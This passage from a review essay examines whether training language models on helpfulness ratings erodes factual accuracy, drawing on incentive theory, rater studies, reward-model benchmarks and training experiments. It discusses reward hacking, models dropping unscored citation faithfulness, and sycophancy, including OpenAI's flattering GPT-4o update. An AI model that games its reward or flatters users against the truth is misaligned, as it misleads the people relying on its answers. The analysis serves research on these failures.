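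In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a cost that depends on all of these efforts. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks, the worker would do some of each, and the employer can measure only the first. Leaving aside measurement noise, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

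B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full rate of 1. If they compete for the worker's energy and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If doing one makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.5. The formula therefore supports the warning against rewarding only what one can measure when the tasks compete, but not when they are independent or help each other.

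In the extreme case, the best contract has no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a contractor remodelling a house, where the owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous or attentive to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor takes no such unmeasured care, that attention to any part of the job takes the same effort, and that the contractor will happily do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their attention into finishing on time, so the owner does better to pay a fixed price and ask for both punctuality and care.

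A language model has no energy to save, but its answers still involve trade-offs in space and tone. A sentence of caveats takes up space that another example could fill, and an answer cannot both hedge a claim and state it with complete confidence. If raters reward examples and confidence, care about the truth has to compete with them. The accuracy that a model brings from its earlier training resembles the care that the contractor supplies for nothing. A high β resembles the fixed price, since it protects what the model already does well by weakening the reward. The drawback in both settings is that weak rewards also produce less of what the employer or developer can measure.

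### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a harsher result for an AI system that optimises without end. In their model, a person values several qualities of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. All the qualities draw on a limited common resource, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls, and each has a minimum value. If the system settles on a final state, every quality missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a quality in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

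Whether this is disastrous depends on how low the unscored quantities can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement, varied content and community well-being, but whose objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, and the designers want the sum of the quantities themselves to be high. Suppose no quantity can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of the other two, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four quantities equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when varied content and community well-being reach zero. As with the three answers about elections, a test halfway through would have shown an improvement.

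A second theorem shows that losses can be unlimited if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted quality can fall low enough. Accuracy fits this theorem less well than the first, since an answer cannot be worse than entirely false. However, the harm from acting on a false answer, about a medicine for example, can be much larger than any change in an accuracy score.

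Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either revising the objective regularly as the system changes the world, or stopping the system from altering the qualities that the objective omits. Shapira and colleagues work out a version of the second remedy for preference training. They subtract just enough reward from answers with the unwanted property to keep those answers from becoming more common. In the example with only A and B, the penalty on A would be 0.10. In theory this is the smallest correction that works, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect the unwanted property, so a developer using it to protect accuracy would still have to recognise false answers, even without scoring every answer for accuracy.

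### When accuracy costs nothing, or helps

Both theories depend on scarcity, but getting a fact right often takes nothing away from other qualities. "538" is no longer than "270", and a model that knows the right number can write it without giving up detail, warmth or confidence. In such cases, the proof that omitted qualities fall to their minimum fails at its first step, because making the answer less accurate frees nothing that could make it more helpful. If accuracy and reward are independent among the starting model's answers to a prompt, the formula for the ideal policy leaves average accuracy unchanged, whatever the value of β. Zero covariance alone guarantees this only for light training. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly and may still damage a model's knowledge by accident, but the reward would not favor that damage.

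Accuracy can also lead raters to prefer an answer. A programmer who runs two pieces of code will probably prefer the one that works. Looking up a source can make a model's answer both more detailed and more accurate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, rewarding the measured task is worth more in cases like this, where it also improves the unmeasured one. Training for helpfulness alone may therefore improve accuracy, provided that raters run the code or read the source.

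Scarcity is most plausible when the model hasn't learned the answer. It can then stay accurate only by hedging, omitting the detail or answering "I don't know", each of which may make the answer look less helpful. The starting model is also most likely to vary between true and false answers in these cases, so the two conditions for losing accuracy tend to occur together. A test made up of well-known facts could therefore miss the problem.

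Developers also stop well short of the endless optimisation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. While β stays above zero, every answer the starting model might have given keeps some probability. Even as β approaches zero, accuracy settles at that of the highest-scoring answer. In the election example, this is answer A, whose accuracy of 0.4 is bad but well above the minimum of zero.

The harm from strong optimisation also depends on how rating errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a rating as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between rating and quality among the top-rated answers weakens extremely slowly. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the correlation turns negative, and the very highest ratings go to answers that fooled the raters. Averaging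 several reward models can cancel out errors peculiar to each, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that it reduces reward hacking, where the score improves but the quality it was meant to measure does not. But averaging won't correct the omission of accuracy if all the reward models learned from judgements that ignored it.

Given these exceptions, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes too far, at least for accuracy, in calling reward hacking "a structural inevitability". The paper applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to reward models and argues that distortion must follow whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. Its more useful contribution is an index that predicts, from the reward model's structure and before deployment, the direction and relative severity of the distortion in each quality. Developers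 need this kind of estimate because accuracy might hardly change on one kind of question and drop sharply on another.

### Removing one reward from a working system

Training the same model twice, with and without a reward for a quality, shows most clearly what happens when that quality goes unscored. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) did this with small models that answer questions about tables. The models write out their reasoning in steps and cite table cells as support for each step. The quality tested was citation faithfulness, which is whether the cited cells actually support the step. A separate language model estimates the probability that they do, and the score is the average over the steps.

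The models first learned the format from 900 worked examples. The researchers had used a program to check the structure of these examples, but had not checked whether the citations supported the reasoning. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The full reward was a weighted sum of four scores: the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (an F1 score, weighted 1), faithfulness (0.5), whether the cited cells existed (0.3) and parsimony, which penalised steps that cited more than three cells (0.2). An answer in the wrong format lost a point. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning, removing one reward at a time, and tested the resulting models on 500 new questions.

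| Model | Training | Citation faithfulness | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Worked examples only | 0.234 | 0.576 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Full reward | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Without the faithfulness reward | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | Worked examples only | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3 8B | Full reward | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3 8B | Without the faithfulness reward | 0.031 | 0.638 |

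When faithfulness had no reward of its own, it fell to half its earlier level in Qwen and to about a ninth in Llama, while the answers in both models got better. The citations were neatly formatted and pointed to real cells, but Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe them as essentially random.

The parsimony reward may explain the drop. After the worked examples alone, a model sometimes cited large blocks of the table (15 cells for a single step in one case), and a broad citation is more likely to include the right cell. Citing three cells or fewer earned full marks for parsimony, so the model's higher-reward early attempts could well have been the less faithful ones, which is the negative covariance the theory requires. A run that left out both rewards would have tested this, but the researchers did not report one. Parsimony also fell when its own reward was left out, from 0.888 after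 the worked examples to 0.604 in Qwen and from 0.830 to 0.575 in Llama.

Qwen's answer score rose from 0.619 to 0.635 when the faithfulness reward was removed, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy read as a mild tension between answering well and justifying the answer. The evidence is weak, since the difference is small for 500 questions and Llama's score fell slightly. The same language model also supplied the faithfulness reward and graded the test, so the models may have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. The faithfulness score of 0.977 could therefore be too high, and the researchers had no human check. This is less of a concern for the low scores, because the models trained without the faithfulness reward had no chance to learn what earned high grades.

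Faithful citation is also a different quality from accuracy. Every run had a separate reward for accuracy, based on overlap with the correct answer, and accuracy held up. A user who read only the answers would have noticed nothing wrong with the models trained without the faithfulness reward, but one who checked the citations would usually have found cells that didn't support the reasoning.

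## Do people reward accuracy when they rate helpfulness?

Helpfulness ratings reward accuracy only if raters notice errors and mark answers down for them. Developers who ask raters only about helpfulness often assume that accuracy will follow, because a false answer isn't much help. Suppose raters notice one error in five and take a point off for each one they notice. A false statement then lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points on average, and a more confident tone or an extra example could easily raise it by as much.

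### What lowers a rater's score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what overall ratings capture by asking crowdworkers to judge 900 answers to writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, describing a product or explaining how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest.

One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They were asked to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to use whatever criteria they thought important, so any penalty for false statements came from their own priorities. A separate group checked the answers for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, the wrong format, factual errors, self-contradiction, refusing a reasonable request, misrepresenting material in the prompt, and offering to do something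 a chatbot can't, such as make a phone call.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, using a regression that sets the weight of weak predictors to zero. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so raters may still mind them.

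Raters penalized false statements, but less heavily than refusals. In the US presidential election example, the apology's error is the kind that lowers scores most, while the detailed answer's error lowers them only a little.

The real difference may be smaller than the regression suggests. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), because refusals are obvious while checking facts takes work. Noisy labels make a penalty look smaller than it is, so raters may care more about the errors they notice than the regression weights imply.

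Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge it separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. A recipe is irrelevant to a question about bicycle repair, but that doesn't make the recipe incorrect, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it influence how they rate each quality. If so, a separate accuracy score will partly measure how much raters liked the answer.

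### Confident errors are harder to notice

In a second experiment, the researchers added an instruction to each prompt to change the tone of the answer. The four instructions asked the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use technical language. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, judged 1,500 new answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

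| Tone of the answer | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did, and tone misled them about where the errors were. They marked cautious answers wrong most often and authoritative answers least often. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers were the most accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, while about a quarter of the authoritative answers contained errors.

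The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error, so they probably didn't look up much.

The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers' because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone and expected a particular result. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much less likely to be chance, although the researchers may also have applied a stricter standard for what counted as an error.

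Answers that sound confident get higher scores, and raters also detect fewer errors in them. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers received the lowest quality scores. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or better answers seem more assertive. If raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, a model can raise its score by dropping its caveats, even when they were right.

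There are some signs that preference training makes models sound more assertive. At the same level of quality, raters found Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, more assertive than the other models, including two from Cohere. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. Cohere's larger model was the least assertive for its quality, so a model doesn't have to sound assertive to score well.

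### Raters who look for errors

The crowdworkers who searched for errors also gave each answer an overall score. For almost every kind of error, those scores followed the errors more closely than did scores from people who had never seen the list. Even if a developer trains only on raters' overall choices between answers, asking raters to check for false statements first may therefore make those choices more sensitive to accuracy, though it can't help with errors they miss.

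Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained and well-paid annotators, or carefully combining several people's judgements, but they tested neither. One reason to think training might help is that ratings of correctness and helpfulness tend to rise and fall together in NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. This could be because annotators consider wrong answers unhelpful, or because they assume that answers they like are correct. Crowdworkers seem to have made the reverse assumption about the misplaced answers, judging them wrong because they disliked them. Only an independent check of the facts can distinguish the two explanations for the HelpSteer ratings.

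Raters also need less skill to catch errors in some tasks than in others. They can easily spot a wrong name in a summary when the original article is on the screen, but have much more trouble telling that an account of a medical treatment is out of date. A developer who finds that raters catch errors in summaries can't assume they will catch them in medical advice.

### What Anthropic's ratings rewarded

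Raters for Anthropic's 2022 assistant often preferred answers with dead links, despite instructions to reward honesty. Bai and colleagues consider such links probably one of the easiest falsehoods to catch. Clicking on a link takes no expertise, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the missed errors, and many raters evidently didn't check.

The preference models still learned a good deal from the crowdworkers' choices. On a test of which answer was more helpful, honest or harmless, the best model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. The largest model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers, who agreed with them about 63% of the time. This gives some support to the hope that individual raters' quirks would cancel out.

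But the models made three confident mistakes on the test, and all three were failures of honesty. In each, one answer admitted ignorance while the other sounded thorough but contained misleading information. The election example was the worst. Most raters may prefer substantial answers to admissions of ignorance, in which case that preference would not cancel out across raters.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what these raters had rewarded. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, compared with roughly 72% for a large preference model trained on the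 same data, so the features seem to capture most of what such a model learns.

Raters were more likely to choose the more truthful answer, other things being equal. They were also more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, which was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

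The preferences for agreement and truth conflict only when the user is wrong. On most questions, a rater can reward both at once, so a developer who checks average accuracy may not notice that raters also reward agreement. GPT-4, not a fact-checker, decided which answers were more truthful, so raters may have been rewarding answers that looked truthful to a language model.

### When the user is wrong

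To test which preference is stronger, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared replies that only corrected the user, replies that also explained why the user was wrong, and replies that agreed convincingly. They scored them all with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That preference model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

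The agreeable reply scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The bare correction gave no reasons, so much of its disadvantage may have come from being unhelpful. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable reply. The results were close only for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, where the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

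The researchers also made the agreeable replies unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and using another preference model to choose the best. The percentages therefore measure how the preference model rates very convincing falsehoods, not how often it favours false answers in ordinary use. Such falsehoods still matter in training because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers.

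Human raters also sometimes chose the false answer, even though the false belief was supposedly someone else's. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each agreeable reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have fixed the preference model.

The researchers then added an opening exchange to the input, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. With this addition, the same preference model selected fewer agreeable falsehoods. It had evidently learned something about which answers were true that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect. This is encouraging for developers because stating the criterion costs much less than collecting new data.

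Researchers told a model to agree with users, sampled up to 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had different judges select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that the ordinary preference model selected were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply still selected sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, presumably because the model had produced no truthful reply in those cases. Prompting the preference model to value truth helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than the ideal judge.

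### Ratings from the people who receive the advice

Many ratings now come from users, who may want to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how people respond to such answers. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one.

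Participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality, and they had more trust in the models that gave them and were more willing to use those models again. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Someone rating an answer after such a conversation may be less able to see what was wrong with it.

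This kind of affirmation is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

The study doesn't show that users prefer factual errors, because whether someone behaved badly is not a fact like the number of electors. People who enjoy hearing that they won an argument may still be annoyed by a wrong date. But a reward based on users' ratings would not distinguish between these cases, and a model that learns to affirm people might also affirm their factual mistakes.

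OpenAI had trouble with this kind of feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

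OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, while the reward based on thumbs data scores the flattering answer 0.25 higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs reward has more than 0.4 times the weight of the main reward. A developer can therefore keep rewarding correct answers and still lose accuracy by adding a reward for answers that users like more.

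The thumbs data was probably not the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It considers thumbs ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

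User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and one of the main checks on the model. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

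### How much of this comes from ratings?

Much of the sycophancy in models appears before preference training, so people's ratings don't fully explain it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training, which followed supervised fine-tuning.

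| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Affirming the user when giving personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of the four increases were in OLMo 3. The first row is the most relevant to accuracy because it covers mathematical and medical questions that the model initially answered correctly. In two of the three model families, preference training made the model more likely to keep its correct answer.

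Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also compared training stages, using 13 model versions from five families. They found that models trained only to predict text rarely gave up a stated answer, but every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found high rates of this behaviour even in models trained only to predict text. The results may differ because it is hard to test a model that has not yet learned to hold a conversation. Either way, supervised fine-tuning alone seems to be enough to produce the behaviour.

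This weakens the case against preference training more than the case against people's preferences. Developers may choose the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning because people like them, or generate them with models that have already had preference training. Yang and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers' choice of data, and recommend dealing with sycophancy throughout training. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They point out that training did not remove it, as it should have if the preference model had strongly discouraged it.

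### Can reward models detect errors?

Even if raters catch an error and choose the other answer, the reward model may not learn that the error was the reason. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. One correct answer in the test says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score from one reward model by only 0.01, from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's score.

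To test this more widely, Liu and colleagues produced right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, leading reward models scored the right answer higher only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. That average covers mathematics, code and safety as well as general facts, so it does not measure factual errors alone, but it shows that style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores.

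Later reward models have done better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 475 prompts that test factual accuracy. For each, a reward model has to pick the only accurate answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the leading models listed in the paper, the best score on these prompts was 87.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 69.9%, and a newer one of the same size scored 84.6%, so developers can improve error detection considerably without a larger model.

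General-purpose language models can also act as judges, but they were not clearly better at this task. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%, although Gemini had the highest mathematics score of the listed models. Both were leading models in mid-2025, and their successors may well do better.

The scores probably overstate how well reward models detect obscure errors. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge which answers were accurate and kept only the answers on which both agreed, with people checking some examples. If both models were wrong about the same fact, they could mark an answer containing that error as accurate. Some of the inaccurate answers also came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes models make without such instructions.

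Training can make factual errors even harder to detect. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were worse at predicting raters' choices when both answers had high scores. As a policy improves, more of the comparisons that matter are between two fluent, detailed answers that differ in a few facts. A reward model that easily gives a garbled answer about elections a low score may not reliably score an answer that gives the total number of electors as 538 above one that gives it as 270.

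An AI judge with a search tool could look up the number instead of relying on what it learned in training. It could also check every claim in an answer, which few human raters would do in the three minutes that a typical comparison seems to have taken in Hosking and colleagues' study. The judge would still need to find a reliable source and read it correctly. It would also need to be told to check the facts, because a judge asked only which answer is more helpful may never search.

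## Does training on helpfulness and ethics make models less accurate?

Raters who judge helpfulness miss many factual errors, and reward models can miss more, so training on their judgements might well make a language model less accurate. Two studies tested this with the preference data Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant, and their results conflict. Li and colleagues trained small open models on the data and found that they got better at recognising immoral acts but worse at picking true answers. Bai and colleagues, who had collected the data, found that similar training made their large models better at picking true answers.

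### More ethical and less truthful

Li and colleagues used Meta's Llama-7B and the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They took about 100,000 of Anthropic's prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

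To measure ethics, the researchers described 983 immoral acts to each model and asked whether each act was wrong. Before training, the models failed to call 56.8% of the acts wrong on average. That share fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. This is presumably a relative fall (for example, from 40% to 30%), because the paper also calls the decline slight.

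This looks like what one would expect when raters score ethics but not accuracy. Other results from the same experiment fit that pattern less well and suggest that any improvement in ethics was narrow. The models' use of toxic language hardly changed, even though Anthropic's raters had judged harmfulness. The models' agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80%, and they became more likely to reveal private information that the user had asked them to protect.

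### Were the models more ethical, or just more agreeable?

One of the 983 acts is a student squinting at a classmate's paper during an exam. The prompt is a question about whether the act is morally wrong, ending with "Between Yes and No, I choose". Since every act is wrong, "Yes" is always correct, and the miss rate is how often a model answers "No".

The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a statement about some group of people, then ends with the same words. "Yes" is always the biased answer. A model that had only learned to say "Yes" more often would therefore look both more ethical and more biased, as the trained models did.

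An earlier version of the study, which used only Pythia models, gives exact scores. There, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. The table shows the results for the two largest models, with the ethics scores reversed to show how often each model answered "Yes".

| Model | Training | "Yes" to stereotypes | "Yes" to immoral acts being wrong | TruthfulQA accuracy |
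|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | None | 25.3% | 3.1% | 36.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Supervised | 91.1% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | PPO | 100% | 79.0% | 10.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 74.9% | 2.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | None | 37.5% | 62.2% | 37.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Supervised | 86.0% | 78.9% | 25.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | PPO | 100% | 79.5% | 24.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | DPO | 80.1% | 46.1% | 30.5% |

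After PPO, both models agreed with all 1,152 stereotypes. A model that does this is unlikely to have become much better at telling right from wrong, so a tendency to answer "Yes" probably explains a good part of the higher ethics score.

A general preference for "Yes" can't explain everything, though. It would have raised both figures, but after DPO the larger model said "Yes" to more than twice as many stereotypes as before and condemned fewer immoral acts. The untrained model's answers also depended on the instructions. Under a different system prompt, with instructions to prefer biased language and to consider unethical acts acceptable, it agreed with 99.5% of the stereotypes and condemned only 6.4% of the acts.

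Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users' claims, and that this made them endorse more stereotypes. That is plausible, but the same inclination would also improve the ethics score. Asking whether an act is wrong hints that it may be, and a model inclined to agree will say that it is. If the explanation is right, the improved ethics score may reflect agreement with users rather than better moral judgment.

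Because the test includes no harmless acts, it can't distinguish a model that has learned some ethics from one that just answers "Yes" more often. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 43 of 100 immoral acts and 43 of 100 harmless ones before training, and to 62 of each afterward. Its miss rate falls from 57% to 38%, almost exactly the improvement that Li and colleagues report for PPO, but it still judges only half of the 200 acts correctly.

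### Did they become less accurate?

The TruthfulQA result is stronger because a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. But the test required a model to pick the true statement and repeat it in its reply, so a model that rambled or answered in its own words could lose the point even if it knew which statement was true.

In the earlier version, the smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, scored 0% after supervised fine-tuning or PPO. Picking options at random would have given them between 160 and 200 correct answers out of 817, so they must not have been picking options at all. In the published version, Li and colleagues excluded models below 1.4 billion parameters because these did not reliably follow the required formats.

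Before training, the larger models followed the format well, in 91.8% of replies for the smallest Pythia and 100% for Llama-7B. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models followed it after training, when accuracy had dropped. Pythia 6.9B followed the format in 97.8% of replies before training. If training had reduced this to about 73%, and the model had still chosen as well as before whenever it followed the format, its accuracy score would have fallen by a quarter without any change in how well it recognised the truth.

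The model's answers could be inconsistent. In one sample reply, to a question about whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the model wrote the number of the correct option, which says that more have died, followed by the text of a false one. Whether this reply is marked right depends on whether the grader goes by the number or the text.

The starting scores were also low. With four or five options, guessing would score 20–25%, and the two Pythia models in the table began at about 37%. Supervised fine-tuning brought the 6.9B model down to roughly the level of guessing. The 2.8B model fell well below it, which could mean either that the format failed or that the model had become more likely to choose the popular misconceptions among the options. Because these models began with little ability to recognise true answers, their results are a poor guide to how training would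 affect a model that can already answer most of the questions correctly.

Still, the models probably got somewhat worse at picking true answers, though it is unclear by how much. Accuracy dropped in every model Li and colleagues tested, with both PPO and DPO, and Llama-7B had followed the format perfectly before training.

### Why did Anthropic find the opposite?

Bai and colleagues trained models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that RLHF raised the large models' scores on the single-answer form of TruthfulQA, and that the gain grew with model size. They thought there was still plenty of room for improvement.

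They presume the gain is related to their instructions, which asked crowdworkers to choose the more "helpful and honest" answer. But this can't explain why the two studies disagree, because Li and colleagues trained on choices made under the same instructions. So neither study tested what happens when raters ignore honesty altogether. Both might have found worse results if the instructions had never mentioned honesty.

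Anthropic's results on general tests were more mixed. Small models got worse at answering questions without examples, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every general test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model has to answer from memory. Preference training may have made the large models more careful about the popular myths in TruthfulQA without giving them any more knowledge.

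Model size is the simplest explanation for the conflict. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment experiments on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and all of Li and colleagues' models were small by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic also saw losses at that size, although on general tests. However, Bai and colleagues note that they collected their data with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers resembled what their largest models would have written anyway. A small model trained on the same data has to imitate a much more capable model, and this mismatch may matter more than size itself.

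Li and colleagues' results can't show whether larger models lose less accuracy, because any difference between small and large models could come from the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they gave the smallest Pythia model a starting learning rate 50 times higher than the one they used for the two largest.

Supervised fine-tuning is another possible explanation. Most of the accuracy loss in Li and colleagues' models occurred during this stage, which Anthropic did not use. Anthropic began with context distillation, a step it compares to simple prompting, and then went straight to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy the preferred answers whole, including their mistakes. In Anthropic's data, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and one could be preferred merely because the other was worse.

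The earlier version of Li and colleagues' study gives this explanation some support. In that version, they appear to have applied DPO without the supervised stage. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the 2.8B model, compared with 23 points after supervised fine-tuning. In the 6.9B model, the losses were 7.4 and 12.3 points, respectively. DPO therefore still lowered accuracy in both models without the supervised stage.

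Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes they saw, using a method that approximates the effect of giving one example more weight. In the supervised stage of training Pythia 6.9B, a few examples seemed to account for most of the change in truthfulness. If so, removing a small amount of bad data might recover much of the lost accuracy. The researchers propose this but don't report training a model on the reduced dataset.

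The test format probably matters too. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form is usually scored using probabilities instead of written replies, so Anthropic's models would have avoided the formatting problem. Bai and colleagues warn that RLHF narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, which can make rigidly formatted tests misleading. They had to rewrite one of their gender bias tests because the trained models hardly ever used the words the test relied on.

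The supervised stage is the best-supported explanation for the loss because the timing fits, though the format may well have exaggerated the loss. Model size and the match between model and data could explain why Anthropic's large models went on to improve. Training one large model with and without the supervised stage, then checking its written answers, would help separate these causes, but neither team did this.

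### Training for warmth

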